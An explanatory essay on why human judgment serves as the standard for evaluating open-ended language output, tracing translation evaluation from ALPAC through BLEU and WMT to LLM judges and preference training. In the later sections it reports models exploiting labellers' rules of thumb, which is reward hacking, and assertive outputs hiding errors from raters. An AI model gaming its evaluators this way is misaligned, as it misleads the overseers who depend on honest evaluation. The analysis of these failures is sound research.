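# Human judgment as the standard for open-ended language tasks, and how automatic metrics are calibrated against it

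## What makes a language task open-ended, and what it means to evaluate one

An open-ended language task has many acceptable outputs and no complete answer key. Examples include translating a letter, summarising a court ruling, replying to a customer and answering a medical question at length. Computer programs now do such work on a large scale, and the people who build them need a way to tell whether a program does it well and whether a new version does it better. Most researchers treat people's judgments as the final test and check cheaper, automatic scores against them.

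The sum 17 + 25 has one right answer, 42, so anyone with the answer key can grade it, even without knowing arithmetic. Multiple-choice questions also have a key, because the question writer fixes the right letter in advance. Nobody can write such a key for an open-ended request like "summarise this article in three sentences", since it would have to list every good summary. Celikyilmaz, Clark and Gao (2020), in *Evaluation of Text Generation*, give this as the main reason generated text is hard to evaluate, noting that a dialogue program can produce several plausible replies to the same message and that a document has more than one fair summary.

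Whether a task is open-ended depends more on the form of the answer than on the subject. *EHRNote-ChatQA* (2026), a test of how well models answer questions about hospital discharge summaries, asks the same clinical questions as both multiple choice and free text. Grading the multiple-choice answers means comparing letters, but a model can word a correct free-text answer in dozens of ways, so a person or a program has to judge whether each response is correct.

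Researchers define open-ended tasks differently. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 3,334 papers on natural language generation (NLG, the production of text by computer). It included tasks whose outputs researchers assess for qualities such as fluency, coherence and relevance, and excluded those whose outputs can be checked by running them or by exact match. Translation is open-ended by that test. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) studied a narrower class, "long-form generation", which excluded translation and computer code. A translator has less freedom than a novelist, but even a four-word sentence can have several good translations.

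### Two translations of one sentence

*BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) contains three English sentences that show why a program cannot grade a translation just by counting words. The paper gives no source sentence, so suppose it is the French *Les gens aiment les voitures étrangères*. A human translator writes "people like foreign cars". This is the reference, the human-written text with which an output can be compared. Two translation programs then produce "consumers prefer imported cars" and "people like visiting places abroad".

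A reader who knows French will choose the cars at once. "Consumers" is narrower than *les gens*, and "prefer" is a little stronger than *aiment*, but the sentence has the right subject and makes roughly the right claim about it. The other sentence is about travel. Counting the words that each output shares with the reference gives the opposite result:

| Output | Shared words | Share of the output's words | Shared pairs of neighbouring words |
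|---|---|---|---|
| consumers prefer imported cars | 1 (cars) | 1 of 4, or 25% | 0 of 3 |
| people like visiting places abroad | 2 (people, like) | 2 of 5, or 40% | 1 of 4 (people like) |

Adjusting for length does not give the better translation the higher score, and neither does counting pairs of words, which gives some credit for word order. Zhang and colleagues report that BLEU, the most common overlap score for translation, and METEOR, which also accepts word stems and synonyms, both score the sentence about travel higher.

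Overlap scores measure how closely an output resembles one good answer, but good answers need not resemble each other. An obvious solution is to collect more references. If a second translator had written "consumers prefer imported cars", that output would have matched perfectly. Sellam and Parikh (2020), in *Evaluating Natural Language Generation with BLEURT*, say that overlap scores can be very accurate when each output has several references. van der Lee, Gatt and colleagues (2019), in *Best practices for the human evaluation of automatically generated text*, are less hopeful. They cite two early translation studies in which extra references did little to bring the scores closer to people's judgments, and a later study which concluded that no attainable number of references would solve the problem. A handful of references might be enough for a four-word sentence, but it is hard to see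 how anyone could collect enough for a page of advice.

References have a second weakness, which has grown as models have improved. Scoring an output by its closeness to a human text assumes that the human text is the best possible answer, so an improvement on it loses marks just as a mistake does. Reiter (2026), in *NLG Evaluation*, points out that such scoring makes no sense where the output may be better than what the person wrote, as now happens in some cases.

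### People who judge, and programs that score

The car example illustrates several terms used throughout this field. A system is the program or model whose outputs are being judged, such as either of the two translation programs. A segment is one judged unit of output, which is a single sentence here but may be a paragraph or a whole reply in other work. A rater is a person who judges outputs, such as a bilingual teacher who reads the French and both English versions. A rating is the mark a rater gives to one output, say 4 out of 5 for the cars and 1 out of 5 for the travel. A pairwise preference is a rater's choice of the better of two outputs for the same input, in this case the cars over the travel.

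Ratings and preferences give different information. Celikyilmaz and colleagues note that comparing outputs side by side has in some cases produced closer agreement among raters, but it shows only relative quality. A rater can prefer one of two translations even when both are bad. Researchers have not settled on either form. In the 284 papers that Mei and colleagues read in full, 26% collected yes-or-no judgments, 22% pairwise comparisons, 22% answers on a Likert scale (graded options, often five) and 21% numeric scores, with some papers using more than one.

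*RARE* (2026), a paper on training models for open-ended writing, includes a small comparison that turns human preferences into a score. Five doctoral students in computer science compared 60 pairs of video scripts, each pair written by two differently trained models for the same request. Three students judged each pair independently, choosing the better script overall or declaring a tie, and two matching votes settled the pair. To reduce bias, the students were not told which model wrote which script, and each model's script came first in half of each student's pairs. A model's preference score is its average over the 60 pairs, with a win counted as 1, a loss as 0, and a tie or three-way split as 0.5. A score of 0.5 would mean that the models were evenly matched.

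Raters need criteria to judge whether one output is better than another. In translation, the two traditional criteria are adequacy, or how much of the original meaning survives, and fluency, or how well the result reads. The sentence about travel is perfectly fluent but fails on adequacy. Other tasks call for other criteria. Van der Lee and colleagues give the example of PARRY, a 1971 chatbot that imitated the speech of a person with paranoid schizophrenia, so coherence and fluency would have been poor measures of its success.

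An automatic metric is a program that scores an output's quality without a person, and the word count in the table above is a crude example. An LLM judge is a large language model prompted to score or compare outputs. For example, someone could give it the French sentence and both translations and ask which translation is better. An LLM judge can recognise a paraphrase and can work with or without a reference. In the free-text half of *EHRNote-ChatQA*, gpt-5.4 was the judge and scored each answer against a reference answer or a set of sources. The researchers left gpt-5.4 out of that comparison.

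Automatic scores are attractive because they are fast and cheap. According to Sellam and Parikh, human evaluation of a few thousand examples can easily take days and dozens of people, whereas a metric can run continuously during a model's training. LLM judges have spread quickly, partly for this reason. Yang and colleagues found them in less than 1% of papers before 2023 and in 46% in 2025, by which time human evaluation had fallen from 51% to 43%. About 95% of papers over the whole period used older kinds of automatic metrics.

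### Reading a correlation

Anyone who uses an automatic metric in place of human raters will want to know whether the two agree. The usual summary is a correlation, a number between −1 and 1. Suppose twenty translation systems each have an average mark from raters and a score from a metric. A correlation of 1 means that the metric's scores rise in exact step with the raters' marks. At 0, a high score from the metric is no guide to a high mark from raters. At −1, the metric's scores fall in exact step as the raters' marks rise, so the systems people like most score lowest.

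The word count ranks the two translations in the opposite order from the teacher, so their correlation is −1. That is not evidence about word counts in general, because any two outputs with different scores must produce a correlation of either 1 or −1. A correlation becomes informative only with a fair number of cases.

Across 23 models in *EHRNote-ChatQA*, accuracy on the multiple-choice questions about clinical content correlated at 0.948 with accuracy on the free-text version, so models that did well in one form generally did well in the other. Like most such correlations, this one compares whole models, so it could be just as high if the judge misgraded many individual answers. It is also unaffected by the overall level of the scores, and would still be 0.948 if every model had scored thirty points lower in free text. Neither set of scores came from people, so the result shows that two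 automatic procedures agree, but not whether a doctor would agree with either.

### What a gold standard is

Papers on generated text routinely call human evaluation the "gold standard". Celikyilmaz and colleagues apply the phrase to almost all tasks in the field, and Mei and colleagues reported in 2026 that it still holds for long texts. In measurement, a gold standard is the method against which others are checked, and it need not be perfect.

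*What is gold standard and what is ground truth?* (Cardoso, Pereira and colleagues, 2014) defines a gold standard in medicine as the best test available under reasonable conditions, and adds that no perfect one exists in practice. Only an autopsy can confirm some diseases with certainty, so doctors use the best test they can perform on a living patient. A better method can also replace the current standard.

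*Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard*, a paper on medical tests, points out that ignoring errors in the standard can make a new test look better or worse than it is. The same can happen in translation. If the teacher picks the truly better output in 90 pairs out of 100, a metric that is always right will agree with her on 90 and seem to have made ten mistakes, while a metric that reproduces all her choices, including the errors, will look flawless.

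The medical comparison is imperfect because a translation offers no physical evidence against which to check a rater's judgment. Dentists can treat a type of X-ray scan as the gold standard for decay between the back teeth because, as Cardoso and colleagues explain, examination of the enamel under a microscope has confirmed its accuracy. The usual check on a translation rater is another rater, perhaps one with more expertise or more time. Human judgment is therefore less well validated than the term "gold standard" suggests. Other evaluation methods should still be checked against it, but by Yang and colleagues' count, only 16% of papers in 2025 explicitly checked an LLM judge against human evaluation.

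### The text and what people do with it

Everything so far concerns how people judge the quality of a text, which researchers call intrinsic evaluation. Extrinsic evaluation measures what the system achieves in use, such as whether readers of a translated manual can repair the machine, or whether patients who consult a chatbot go to hospital when they should. People take part in both, but extrinsic evaluation does not measure their opinion of the text.

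Extrinsic studies are rare. In a sample of 89 papers from two conferences in 2018, van der Lee and colleagues found only three (about 3%). An earlier survey covering 2005 to 2014 had put the share at nearly 25%. Extrinsic studies are the most expensive kind of evaluation to run, and van der Lee and colleagues suspect that the decline also reflects a shift towards small tasks that aren't designed with users in mind. Reiter still finds very little measurement of real-world effects in 2026.

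An experiment on medical advice shows how far the two kinds of evidence can diverge. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, wrote ten scenarios in which a person falls ill at home and must decide what to do. For each, doctors chose the right course of action, on a five-point scale from self-care to an ambulance, and listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. Given the full scenario, three language models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average. The researchers then randomly assigned 1,298 people in the UK either to consult one of these models or to use whatever they would normally use, which for most meant internet search or their own knowledge. People who consulted a model named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The control group did significantly better at this, but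 the groups did not differ significantly in choosing the right course of action.

Much of the models' medical knowledge was lost in their conversations with users. In 16 of 30 transcripts that the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out some of the necessary information. The models mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two thirds to three quarters of conversations, but users often failed to include it in their final answer. Newer models than those tested (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) may be better at drawing out missing symptoms, but their answers to complete scenarios would not show whether they are. Bean and colleagues also tried using language models to simulate the patients, which is cheaper, but the simulated users scored better than the real ones and only weakly predicted their results.

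## How human judgment became the standard

Researchers began asking people to rate machine translations because they had no way to measure quality directly. *Some Psychological Methods for Evaluating the Quality of Translations* (Miller and Beebe-Center, 1956) described the ideal measure as how far a translation preserved the exact meaning of the original. Because meaning had no accepted definition, the paper turned to more modest methods, such as asking several competent judges for their opinion or comparing the translation with another of undisputed excellence. Human evaluation still uses the first method, and overlap metrics such as BLEU use the second.

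### Carroll's experiment for ALPAC

In 1964 the US government set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), a group of seven scientists, to assess progress in machine translation. The committee complained that the government had no reliable way to measure the quality of a translation, and one member, the Harvard psychologist John Carroll, ran an experiment to find one. People remember ALPAC's 1966 report mainly for its scepticism, which led the government to cut research funding drastically. But Hutchins (1996) thought that some of the appendices, Carroll's in particular, had as much impact as the report itself.

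Carroll (1966), in *An Experiment in Evaluating the Quality of Translations*, separated intelligibility, or how clearly a translation reads, from fidelity, or how well it keeps the sense of the original. His intelligibility scale ran from 1 to 9, with a description of each point. A sentence rated 9 reads like ordinary text. Readers can understand the general idea of a sentence rated 5 only after considerable study, and they can't understand a sentence rated 1 however long they think about it.

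He measured fidelity indirectly. The rater worked out what they could from the translation, then read the original and rated how much the original added. A high rating counted against the translation, because if the original made "all the difference in the world", the translation had failed to convey the meaning.

Carroll applied both scales to six English translations of the Russian book *Machine and Thought*, three by people and three by computers. He drew 144 sentences at random from four passages. The raters were eighteen Harvard students who knew no Russian and eighteen English speakers who read scientific Russian well. The students compared the translations with a carefully prepared English version instead of the Russian original. After an hour's training, each rater judged one translation of each sentence over three 90-minute sessions. The raters knew that machines had produced some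 of the translations, but not which ones.

The students gave the three human translations average marks of 8.30, 8.21 and 7.36 for intelligibility, and the three machine translations 5.72, 5.50 and 4.73. Every human translation scored significantly higher than every machine translation. The scale could also separate translations of the same kind, since the two better human translations scored significantly higher than the third.

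The raters who knew Russian took longer and gave slightly higher marks for intelligibility, but they distinguished between the six translations no better than the students did. Carroll was inclined to trust the students more, because they resembled the people who would use the translations. But the students depended on the prepared English version, so an error in it would have counted against a correct translation.

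The two scales measured almost the same thing. When Carroll averaged the marks, the most intelligible translations were also the most faithful, and the scales gave different information for only a few sentences. The raters also timed themselves with stopwatches, and their reading times followed the same pattern.

Carroll concluded that people can make "highly reliable assessments" of translations. Scores varied little between raters, though he still advised using at least three or four. They varied far more between sentences, and some machine-translated sentences scored higher than some human ones, so a reliable average requires a large sample of sentences. This is good evidence that raters are consistent, but the test was easy because the worst human translation and the best machine translation were more than a point and a half apart. Apart from the reading times, nothing in the study tested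 whether higher-rated translations served readers better.

### From expert panels to ordinary readers

In the early 1990s, the US Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, also known as DARPA) was funding three research systems that were hard to compare because they worked on different principles and translated from different languages: CANDIDE from French, PANGLOSS from Spanish and LINGSTAT from Japanese. In 1992 its evaluators asked a panel of three professional translators for each language to grade the outputs, using a scheme modelled on the US government's scheme for grading human translators.

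In *The ARPA MT Evaluation Methodologies*, White, O'Connell and O'Mara (1994) explain why the evaluators abandoned the panels. It was hard to find enough experts who could commit a week or more, and harder still to get them to agree. The systems also made so many errors, of such unusual kinds, that the evaluators had to alter the grading scheme. They had chosen an established scheme to avoid introducing their own biases, and altering it risked introducing them after all.

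The replacement needed only literate English speakers as raters. They judged adequacy by comparing the system's output with an expert translation divided into short fragments, marking from 1 to 5 how much of each fragment's meaning they could find in the output. They judged fluency by marking from 1 to 5 how well each sentence read as English, without seeing the expert translation.

White, O'Connell and Carlson (1993), in *Evaluation of Machine Translation*, tested this method on outputs that the 1992 panels had already graded. Nine raters took 11 minutes per passage for adequacy and 4 for fluency, while the panels had taken 26. The new scores also separated the systems more clearly. The F-ratio, which is the spread between systems' averages divided by the spread of scores within each system, was 4.1 for adequacy and 3.3 for fluency, compared with 2.2 for the panels. A high F-ratio shows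 that raters could tell the systems apart, not that they ranked them correctly, but the best and worst systems were the same under both methods.

ARPA also tested comprehension. In 1992 the evaluators had professionals translate English newspaper articles into the three foreign languages, used the systems to translate them back into English, and gave readers multiple-choice questions. They abandoned this method because they could not tell whether the system or the professional translator had caused a wrong answer. Later tests started from texts written in the foreign language.

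The full set of three tests began in 1993. *Evaluation in the ARPA Machine Translation Program* (White and O'Connell, 1994) reports that eleven raters made over 12,500 decisions. By January 1994 there were thirty raters, who each made 769 judgments on average in a single day. White (1996) describes the principle as breaking subjective opinions into a large sample of small units. Even so, the 1994 scores depended significantly on who the rater was and on the order of the texts. Raters in their teens and early twenties had tended to skip items, but a compulsory ten-minute break almost eliminated this problem.

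Unlike Carroll's two scales, the ARPA measures sometimes disagreed about which system was better:

| Test | System | Fluency | Adequacy | Comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French, 1993 | CANDIDE | 0.580 | 0.670 | 0.729 |
| French, 1993 | SYSTRAN | 0.540 | 0.743 | 0.813 |
| Japanese, 1994 | LINGSTAT | 0.114 | 0.147 | 0.509 |
| Japanese, 1994 | SYSTRAN | not given | 0.223 | 0.386 |

CANDIDE, a statistical system, wrote slightly more fluent English than the commercial system SYSTRAN but conveyed less of the meaning. Among the Japanese systems, LINGSTAT scored lowest for both fluency and adequacy, yet its readers answered the most questions correctly. With so few systems and only twenty passages, this may be a quirk of the texts, but it is an early case in which people's ratings of translations disagreed with how well they could use them.

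### BLEU, an understudy for human judges

Human evaluation on this scale could take weeks or months, while developers were changing their systems every day. In *BLEU*, Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002) offered a program for use when people needed quick or frequent results. They called it an "automated understudy to skilled human judges", and its name stands for "bilingual evaluation understudy".

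BLEU first calculates the proportion of an output's words that also occur in a reference, as in the word count for the two sentences about cars and travel. It then does the same for runs of two, three and four consecutive words. A run of *n* words is called an n-gram, and the proportion of n-grams that match is the n-gram precision.

A system could inflate this count by repeating a common word. Papineni and colleagues give the example of an output of "the" repeated seven times, with "The cat is on the mat" as one of its references. All seven words occur in the reference, so the simple precision is 7/7. BLEU therefore clips each word's count at the highest number of times the word occurs in any single reference. "The" occurs twice in that sentence, so the clipped precision is 2/7. For each n-gram length from one to four, BLEU divides the total clipped matches over the whole test set by the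 total number of n-grams of that length in the output, which gives four precisions, *p*₁ to *p*₄.

Very short outputs are another loophole. The output "of the" would have perfect precision against a long reference that contained those two words. The usual remedy is recall, the share of the reference that the output covers, but recall works badly with several references. If three translators wrote "I always do", "I invariably do" and "I perpetually do", the output with the best recall would be "I always invariably perpetually do". BLEU instead applies a brevity penalty, BP, which depends on the total length of the output, *c*, and the total length of the references closest to it in length, *r*:

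BP = 1 if *c* > *r*, and e^(1 − *r*/*c*) otherwise

BLEU = BP × (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄)^(1/4)

The fourth root makes this a geometric mean. Precision falls steeply as the runs of words get longer, so in an ordinary average the single words would outweigh the longer matches. The score ranges from 0 to 1.

In *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research*, Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn (2006) compare an 18-word output about a man on his way to Miami with four references, counting punctuation marks as words. The output matches the references on 15 of 18 single words, 10 of 17 pairs, 5 of 16 triples and 3 of 15 runs of four. The geometric mean of these fractions is 0.42. The closest reference is also 18 words long, so there is no brevity penalty and the score stays at 0.42. If the output had been 15 words long with the same precisions, the brevity penalty would have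 been e^(1 − 18/15), or 0.82, and the score would have dropped to 0.34.

To validate BLEU, Papineni and colleagues compared it with human raters on five sets of Chinese-to-English translations. Three came from commercial systems, one from a native English speaker and one from a person who was a native speaker of neither language. Ten native English speakers and ten native Chinese speakers living in the United States rated the translations of 50 sentences from 1 to 5. The English speakers judged only how well the text read. BLEU's correlation with the average ratings was 0.99 for the English speakers and 0.96 for the Chinese speakers.

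These figures helped establish BLEU's reputation, but they rest on five data points, from three machine systems and two human translators. The machine translations scored between 0.05 and 0.09 on BLEU and the human ones 0.19 and 0.26, and a gap that wide can produce a high correlation almost by itself. More impressively, BLEU also detected a small difference between the two best machines, which both groups of raters confirmed. BLEU agreed most closely with the English speakers, who were not checking the meaning. BLEU and the English speakers put the native speaker clearly ahead of the other human translator, whereas the bilingual raters found no significant difference between the two.

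Papineni and colleagues did not expect BLEU to be right about individual sentences, but relied on its errors averaging out over a large test set. Their paper starts from the premise that a translation is better the closer it is to a professional human translation, and BLEU measures that closeness. They also tested BLEU against people's ratings, which would have been unnecessary if closeness were the same as quality. They therefore treated those ratings as the standard and closeness as a way to predict them.

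### When BLEU and the raters disagreed

In practice, BLEU soon took the place of human judges. Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn complained that conference papers routinely claimed better translation based on a higher BLEU score, without showing any translations. Developers also tuned their systems directly to raise the score.

Their first objection was theoretical. BLEU rewards matching runs of words but ignores the order of those runs. Cutting the Miami output wherever two neighbouring words match no pair in the references gives eight pieces, which can be arranged in 8!, or 40,320, ways without lowering the score. One arrangement begins "which will he was, when taken". Callison-Burch and colleagues admit that these versions are artificial, but if BLEU cannot distinguish them from the original, a higher BLEU score does not guarantee a better translation.

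In 2005, NIST, the US standards institute, evaluated Arabic-to-English translation systems. The entry that human raters liked best came only sixth on BLEU. One of its sentences said that Iran's foreign minister "will not attend" a conference, where the reference said he "would boycott" it. The paraphrase added nothing to its BLEU score, but raters gave the sentence 5 and 4 for adequacy. They gave 3 and 2 to another system's muddled version, which had about as many n-grams matching the reference.

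Across the seven entries, BLEU scores accounted for only 14% of the variation in raters' marks for adequacy. With the raters' favourite entry excluded, they accounted for 87%. English speakers had produced that entry by choosing among alternative machine translations of each phrase and editing the result. The other six entries came from statistical systems trained on the same data, most of which had been tuned to BLEU. BLEU can therefore work well when systems are alike but fail when they differ in kind.

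The researchers checked this with two kinds of fully automatic system. They compared Systran, which used hand-written rules, with a statistical system they trained on so little data that its BLEU score was only just above Systran's. Three judges then marked translations of 300 French sentences. By their marks, BLEU vastly underestimated Systran. Callison-Burch and colleagues still recommended BLEU for tracking changes to one system or comparing similar systems, but not for comparing systems built on different principles.

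The organisers of the Workshop on Statistical Machine Translation, which later became the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), changed their rules at about the same time. In 2005 they ranked systems by BLEU alone. In 2006 they added a limited human evaluation, and in 2007 they made human evaluation the primary measure. Callison-Burch, Fordyce and colleagues (2007) state the new rule in *(Meta-) Evaluation of Machine Translation*: "We take the human judgments to be authoritative". More than 100 people spent 330 hours making over 81,000 judgments, which the organisers used to rank the systems and to test eleven automatic metrics.

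The results differed greatly depending on whether people or automatic metrics ranked the systems. Systran's entry came first in 32% of the human rankings but only 2% of the automatic ones. The University of Edinburgh's entry came first in 20% of the human rankings and 41% of the automatic ones, partly because it competed in every language pair. For translation into English, BLEU's rankings had an average correlation of 0.67 with the human rankings. Three less popular metrics did better, and the best reached 0.79.

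The raters were not especially consistent, however. Two people who marked the same sentence for fluency on the five-point scale gave the same mark only 40% of the time. Kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 when raters always agree, was 0.25 for fluency and 0.23 for adequacy. It rose to 0.37 when people ranked several translations of a sentence from best to worst, which was also faster. Fluency and adequacy marks were so closely correlated that Callison-Burch and colleagues wondered whether the distinction was real, a doubt that Carroll's results might have raised forty years earlier.

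From 2008, testing metrics was a separate competition. The Workshop on Statistical Machine Translation's *Shared Task* (2008) invited developers to submit their metrics' rankings of the translation systems, and the organisers calculated how well each correlated with the human evaluation. In *Findings of the 2009 Workshop on Statistical Machine Translation*, Callison-Burch, Koehn and colleagues (2009) "define the manual evaluation to be primary" and use it to validate the automatic metrics. They made the ranking of whole sentences the official measure, and more than 160 people contributed 479 hours to the manual evaluation.

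The 2009 organisers justified the rule with a "contention" they did not try to prove, that automatic measures are "an imperfect substitute for human assessment of translation quality". The earlier disagreements support it, because in cases like "will not attend" anyone can read the sentences and see that the metric was wrong. But nobody had shown in the same way that the raters were right where the better translation was less obvious, and raters agreed less on the official ranking task in 2009 (kappa 0.32) than in 2007. WMT nevertheless still ranks systems by human evaluation in 2026.

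### The same pattern in generated text

Researchers who build programs to write text from data traditionally tested them by measuring what readers did with the text. Reiter and Belz (2009), in *An Investigation into the Validity of Some Metrics*, say that the field regarded such tests as the most meaningful, but they were slow and expensive. To test a program that wrote letters encouraging people to quit smoking, Reiter and others sent its letters or control letters to 2,000 smokers and counted how many quit. The study took 20 months and cost £75,000. Asking people to compare computer-written weather forecasts with human ones took two months and no outside grant. Human ratings probably became the most popular method, and in the 2000s some researchers began to replace them with the automatic metric BLEU, which was even cheaper.

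Belz and Reiter (2006), in *Comparing Automatic and Human Evaluation of NLG Systems*, tested whether such metrics agreed with people about complete text-generation systems, because they knew of no earlier study that had. Five systems wrote short wind forecasts for offshore oil rigs. SumTime used hand-written rules, and the other four made varying use of statistics from past forecasts to choose their words. Nine people with experience of reading such forecasts and 21 without it scored the texts from 0 to 5.

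NIST, a variant of BLEU that gives rare n-grams more weight, had a correlation of 0.83 with the experienced readers' marks, compared with 0.79 for BLEU and only 0.61 for ROUGE, a recall-based metric designed for summaries. The correlations for NIST and BLEU are fairly high, but every metric scored a statistical system higher than SumTime, which both groups of readers ranked first.

Belz and Reiter suggest that the metrics gave higher scores to systems that copied human forecasters' wording, even when it was vague. Forecasters wrote "by late evening" more often than "by midnight", but SumTime used "by midnight" because its developers had learned that readers were unsure what forecasters meant by the other phrase. Experienced readers preferred SumTime's forecasts to those written by professional forecasters.

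However, the average correlation between one experienced reader and the group was 0.80, slightly lower than the 0.82 for NIST. Belz and Reiter concluded that a metric with good references might be more accurate than an evaluation by one or two experts. When they reanalysed the experiment in 2009 with a different statistical test, SumTime's lead over the best statistical system was not significant in either group. The 2006 paper's criticism of the metrics also rests on a stated assumption, beginning with the words "If we assume that the human evaluation scores are the most valid".

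A second experiment included systems that chose what information to report as well as how to word it. Reiter and Belz concluded that metrics might be a useful guide to the quality of the language but not of the content, and even for language the evidence was weaker than they would have liked. They also noted that researchers knew little about how well ratings predict a text's usefulness. In one study of intensive care for newborn babies, medical staff preferred graphs to written summaries but were more likely to make the right decision with the summaries.

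Overlap metrics did worse on dialogue. *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (Liu, Lowe and colleagues, 2016) compared several metrics with people's ratings of individual replies. It found very weak correlations for Twitter conversations and none for technical-support chats about the Ubuntu operating system. *Why We Need New Evaluation Metrics for NLG* (Novikova, Dušek and colleagues, 2017) found only weak agreement for sentences describing restaurants and hotels, though the metrics were more reliable for comparing whole systems and detecting very poor outputs. Both papers treated the mismatch as a failure of the metrics, as the WMT organisers had.

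### From test to training signal

Developers had long trained translation systems to score well on BLEU. Once human judgment was the accepted standard, it made sense to train on that instead, but a model in training produces far more outputs than people can read. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, addressed this with a reward model, a second model that learns to predict which output people will prefer. Labellers picked the best of four outputs, and the reward model learned from their choices. The researchers then trained the language model to produce text that the reward model scored highly.

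About 5,000 human comparisons were enough to train a model to continue stories in a more positive or more descriptive style, while summarisation took 60,000. Stiennon and colleagues developed the method for summaries in 2020, and OpenAI used it in 2022 to train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, to follow instructions.

Training a model on human preferences makes those preferences a weaker test of it, because consistent labeller mistakes can affect both the model and the evaluation. For example, the summarization models that Ziegler and colleagues trained mostly copied whole sentences from the article, and labellers rated the results very highly. The researchers suspected that the labellers were relying on simple rules of thumb, which the models had learned to exploit.

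## Does human preference settle which output is better?

The organisers of WMT made human judgments authoritative without proving that the raters were right, and most researchers have followed them. They seldom spell out why, but the reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. An open-ended task has no complete answer key.
2. The text is for people to read and use.
3. People who read two outputs can tell which is better.
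4. Their preference is therefore the final test of quality, and an automatic metric has authority only as far as it agrees with them.

Step 4 is a fair description of current practice, judging by *The Illusion of a Perfect Metric* (Oliva, Correia and colleagues, 2025).

Premise 1 is true, but a task without a complete answer key may still have a partial one. For example, anyone with the original article can check whether a summary gives the right year. Premise 2 explains why readers matter, but it doesn't show that they like a text more when it serves them better. The argument therefore depends heavily on premise 3, which experiments can test.

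The claim that human preference settles which output is better can mean two things. On a strong reading, an output is better because people prefer it, much as a joke is funny because people laugh. Raters could be careless, but they couldn't be wrong about which output was better. On a weak reading, quality is something else, such as accuracy or usefulness, and preference is the best evidence of it. Raters can then be wrong, and their judgment settles the question only when nobody has better evidence.

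A defender of the strong reading might reply that the preferences that count are the ones people would have if they knew the facts and had time to think. This version is more plausible, but nobody can observe such preferences directly. The votes researchers collect would only be evidence of them, so in practice it has much the same consequences as the weak reading.

### A poem, a summary and medical advice

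The strong reading, that quality is preference, is most plausible for a poem. *The author is dead, but what if they never lived?* (2025), a study of Czech poetry, describes an earlier experiment in which Porter and Machery asked people with no expertise in poetry to guess whether a person or the language model GPT-3.5 had written each poem. They guessed right 46.6% of the time, slightly below chance, and rated the AI poems higher for beauty and rhythm. If quality is preference, the AI poems were better in those respects, at least for those readers. Since there is no correct answer to check against, anyone who disagrees must argue that some readers are better judges of poetry than others.

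How much readers like a poem can depend on who they think wrote it, as well as on its words. *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) reanalysed the answers of 230 of Porter and Machery's readers, who had rated each poem before guessing its author. For each extra point on the seven-point rating scale, the share of readers who guessed that a person wrote the poem rose by 11.5 percentage points. Readers gave higher ratings to poems they believed were by a person than to poems they believed were by AI, and the gap was about as large as the effect of telling other readers who the author was. The strong reading therefore needs a rule about whether readers should know the author, and their preferences don't supply one.

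A summary with a false claim is a much harder case for the strong reading. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of evaluation methods, gives the example of a summary that changes "former London mayoral candidate" to "former London mayor". Readers who haven't seen the article might well prefer this version, which is shorter and reads smoothly, but the claim is false however many of them prefer it.

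The weak reading is still consistent with this example, but comparing the summary with the article gives better evidence here than preference does. A person may still make that comparison, but "Is this in the article?" is a different question from "Which do you prefer?", and the argument above contains an unstated shift from one to the other. Preference remains useful for choosing between two accurate summaries.

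Medical advice needs to be accurate, and patients need to be able to understand and use it. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) collected 150 questions that people had asked doctors online and had the language model GPT-3 answer them too. Four physicians graded the accuracy of the model's answers. Then 96 lay people read a mixture of answers without being told the source. They judged the accurate AI answers valid 95% of the time, the inaccurate ones 87% and the doctors' answers 81%. They also trusted the inaccurate AI answers about as much as the doctors' and were about as willing to follow them.

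GPT-3 is long out of date, and the physicians' grades are open to doubt. Physicians who knew the source of each answer rated the AI answers much less accurate than the doctors', but six others who didn't know found no significant difference. Some of the answers labelled "low accuracy" may therefore have been more accurate than that. Lay readers also did better in more recent work. *But it sounded confident*, a study of chatbot advice on symptoms, found that participants often recognised inaccurate advice, and that accuracy affected their trust more than anything else the researchers varied.

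People can judge advice as more or less reliable for reasons unrelated to its content. Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024), in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, gave 2,280 people identical advice and varied only the supposed source. People rated it as less reliable and less empathetic when they thought AI was involved. Such ratings partly reflect the supposed source, though it may be sensible to take the source into account. Lay preference is therefore weaker evidence of accuracy than a blind check by doctors, but it may be the best evidence of clarity.

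### Confident, long and flattering answers

Premise 3 is doubtful even for ordinary tasks if raters care more about how an output is written than whether it is true. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, tested this on product descriptions, news summaries and how-to guides. One group of crowdworkers gave each output an overall score from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. Another group checked the same outputs for ten kinds of error. The researchers then estimated how much each kind of error lowered the overall score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it most, much more than factual errors or misrepresenting material in the request did.

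A second experiment varied how confident the models sounded. The researchers added a hidden instruction to each request, telling the model either to answer authoritatively and persuasively or to be cautious and uncertain, as if unfamiliar with the topic. Crowdworkers again looked for errors, and the researchers checked a sample themselves. Leaving out refusals, they found factual errors in these shares of the responses:

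| Style of response | According to crowdworkers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction about style | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers' error counts rank the styles in the opposite order to the researchers'. The cautious answers were the most accurate, probably because they were shorter and made fewer claims, but the crowdworkers found the most errors in them. The researchers' figures are rough, since they seem to come from only about 60 responses in each style, and the researchers knew what they were testing. But these limits don't easily explain why the crowdworkers missed so many errors. Even in responses written without any instruction about style, they found only about a fifth as many as the researchers did.

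*But it sounded confident* seems to contradict this, because the chatbot's tone had little effect on participants. However, participants tended to see the chatbot as confident even when its wording was tentative, so the study may not have varied perceived confidence enough to test the effect.

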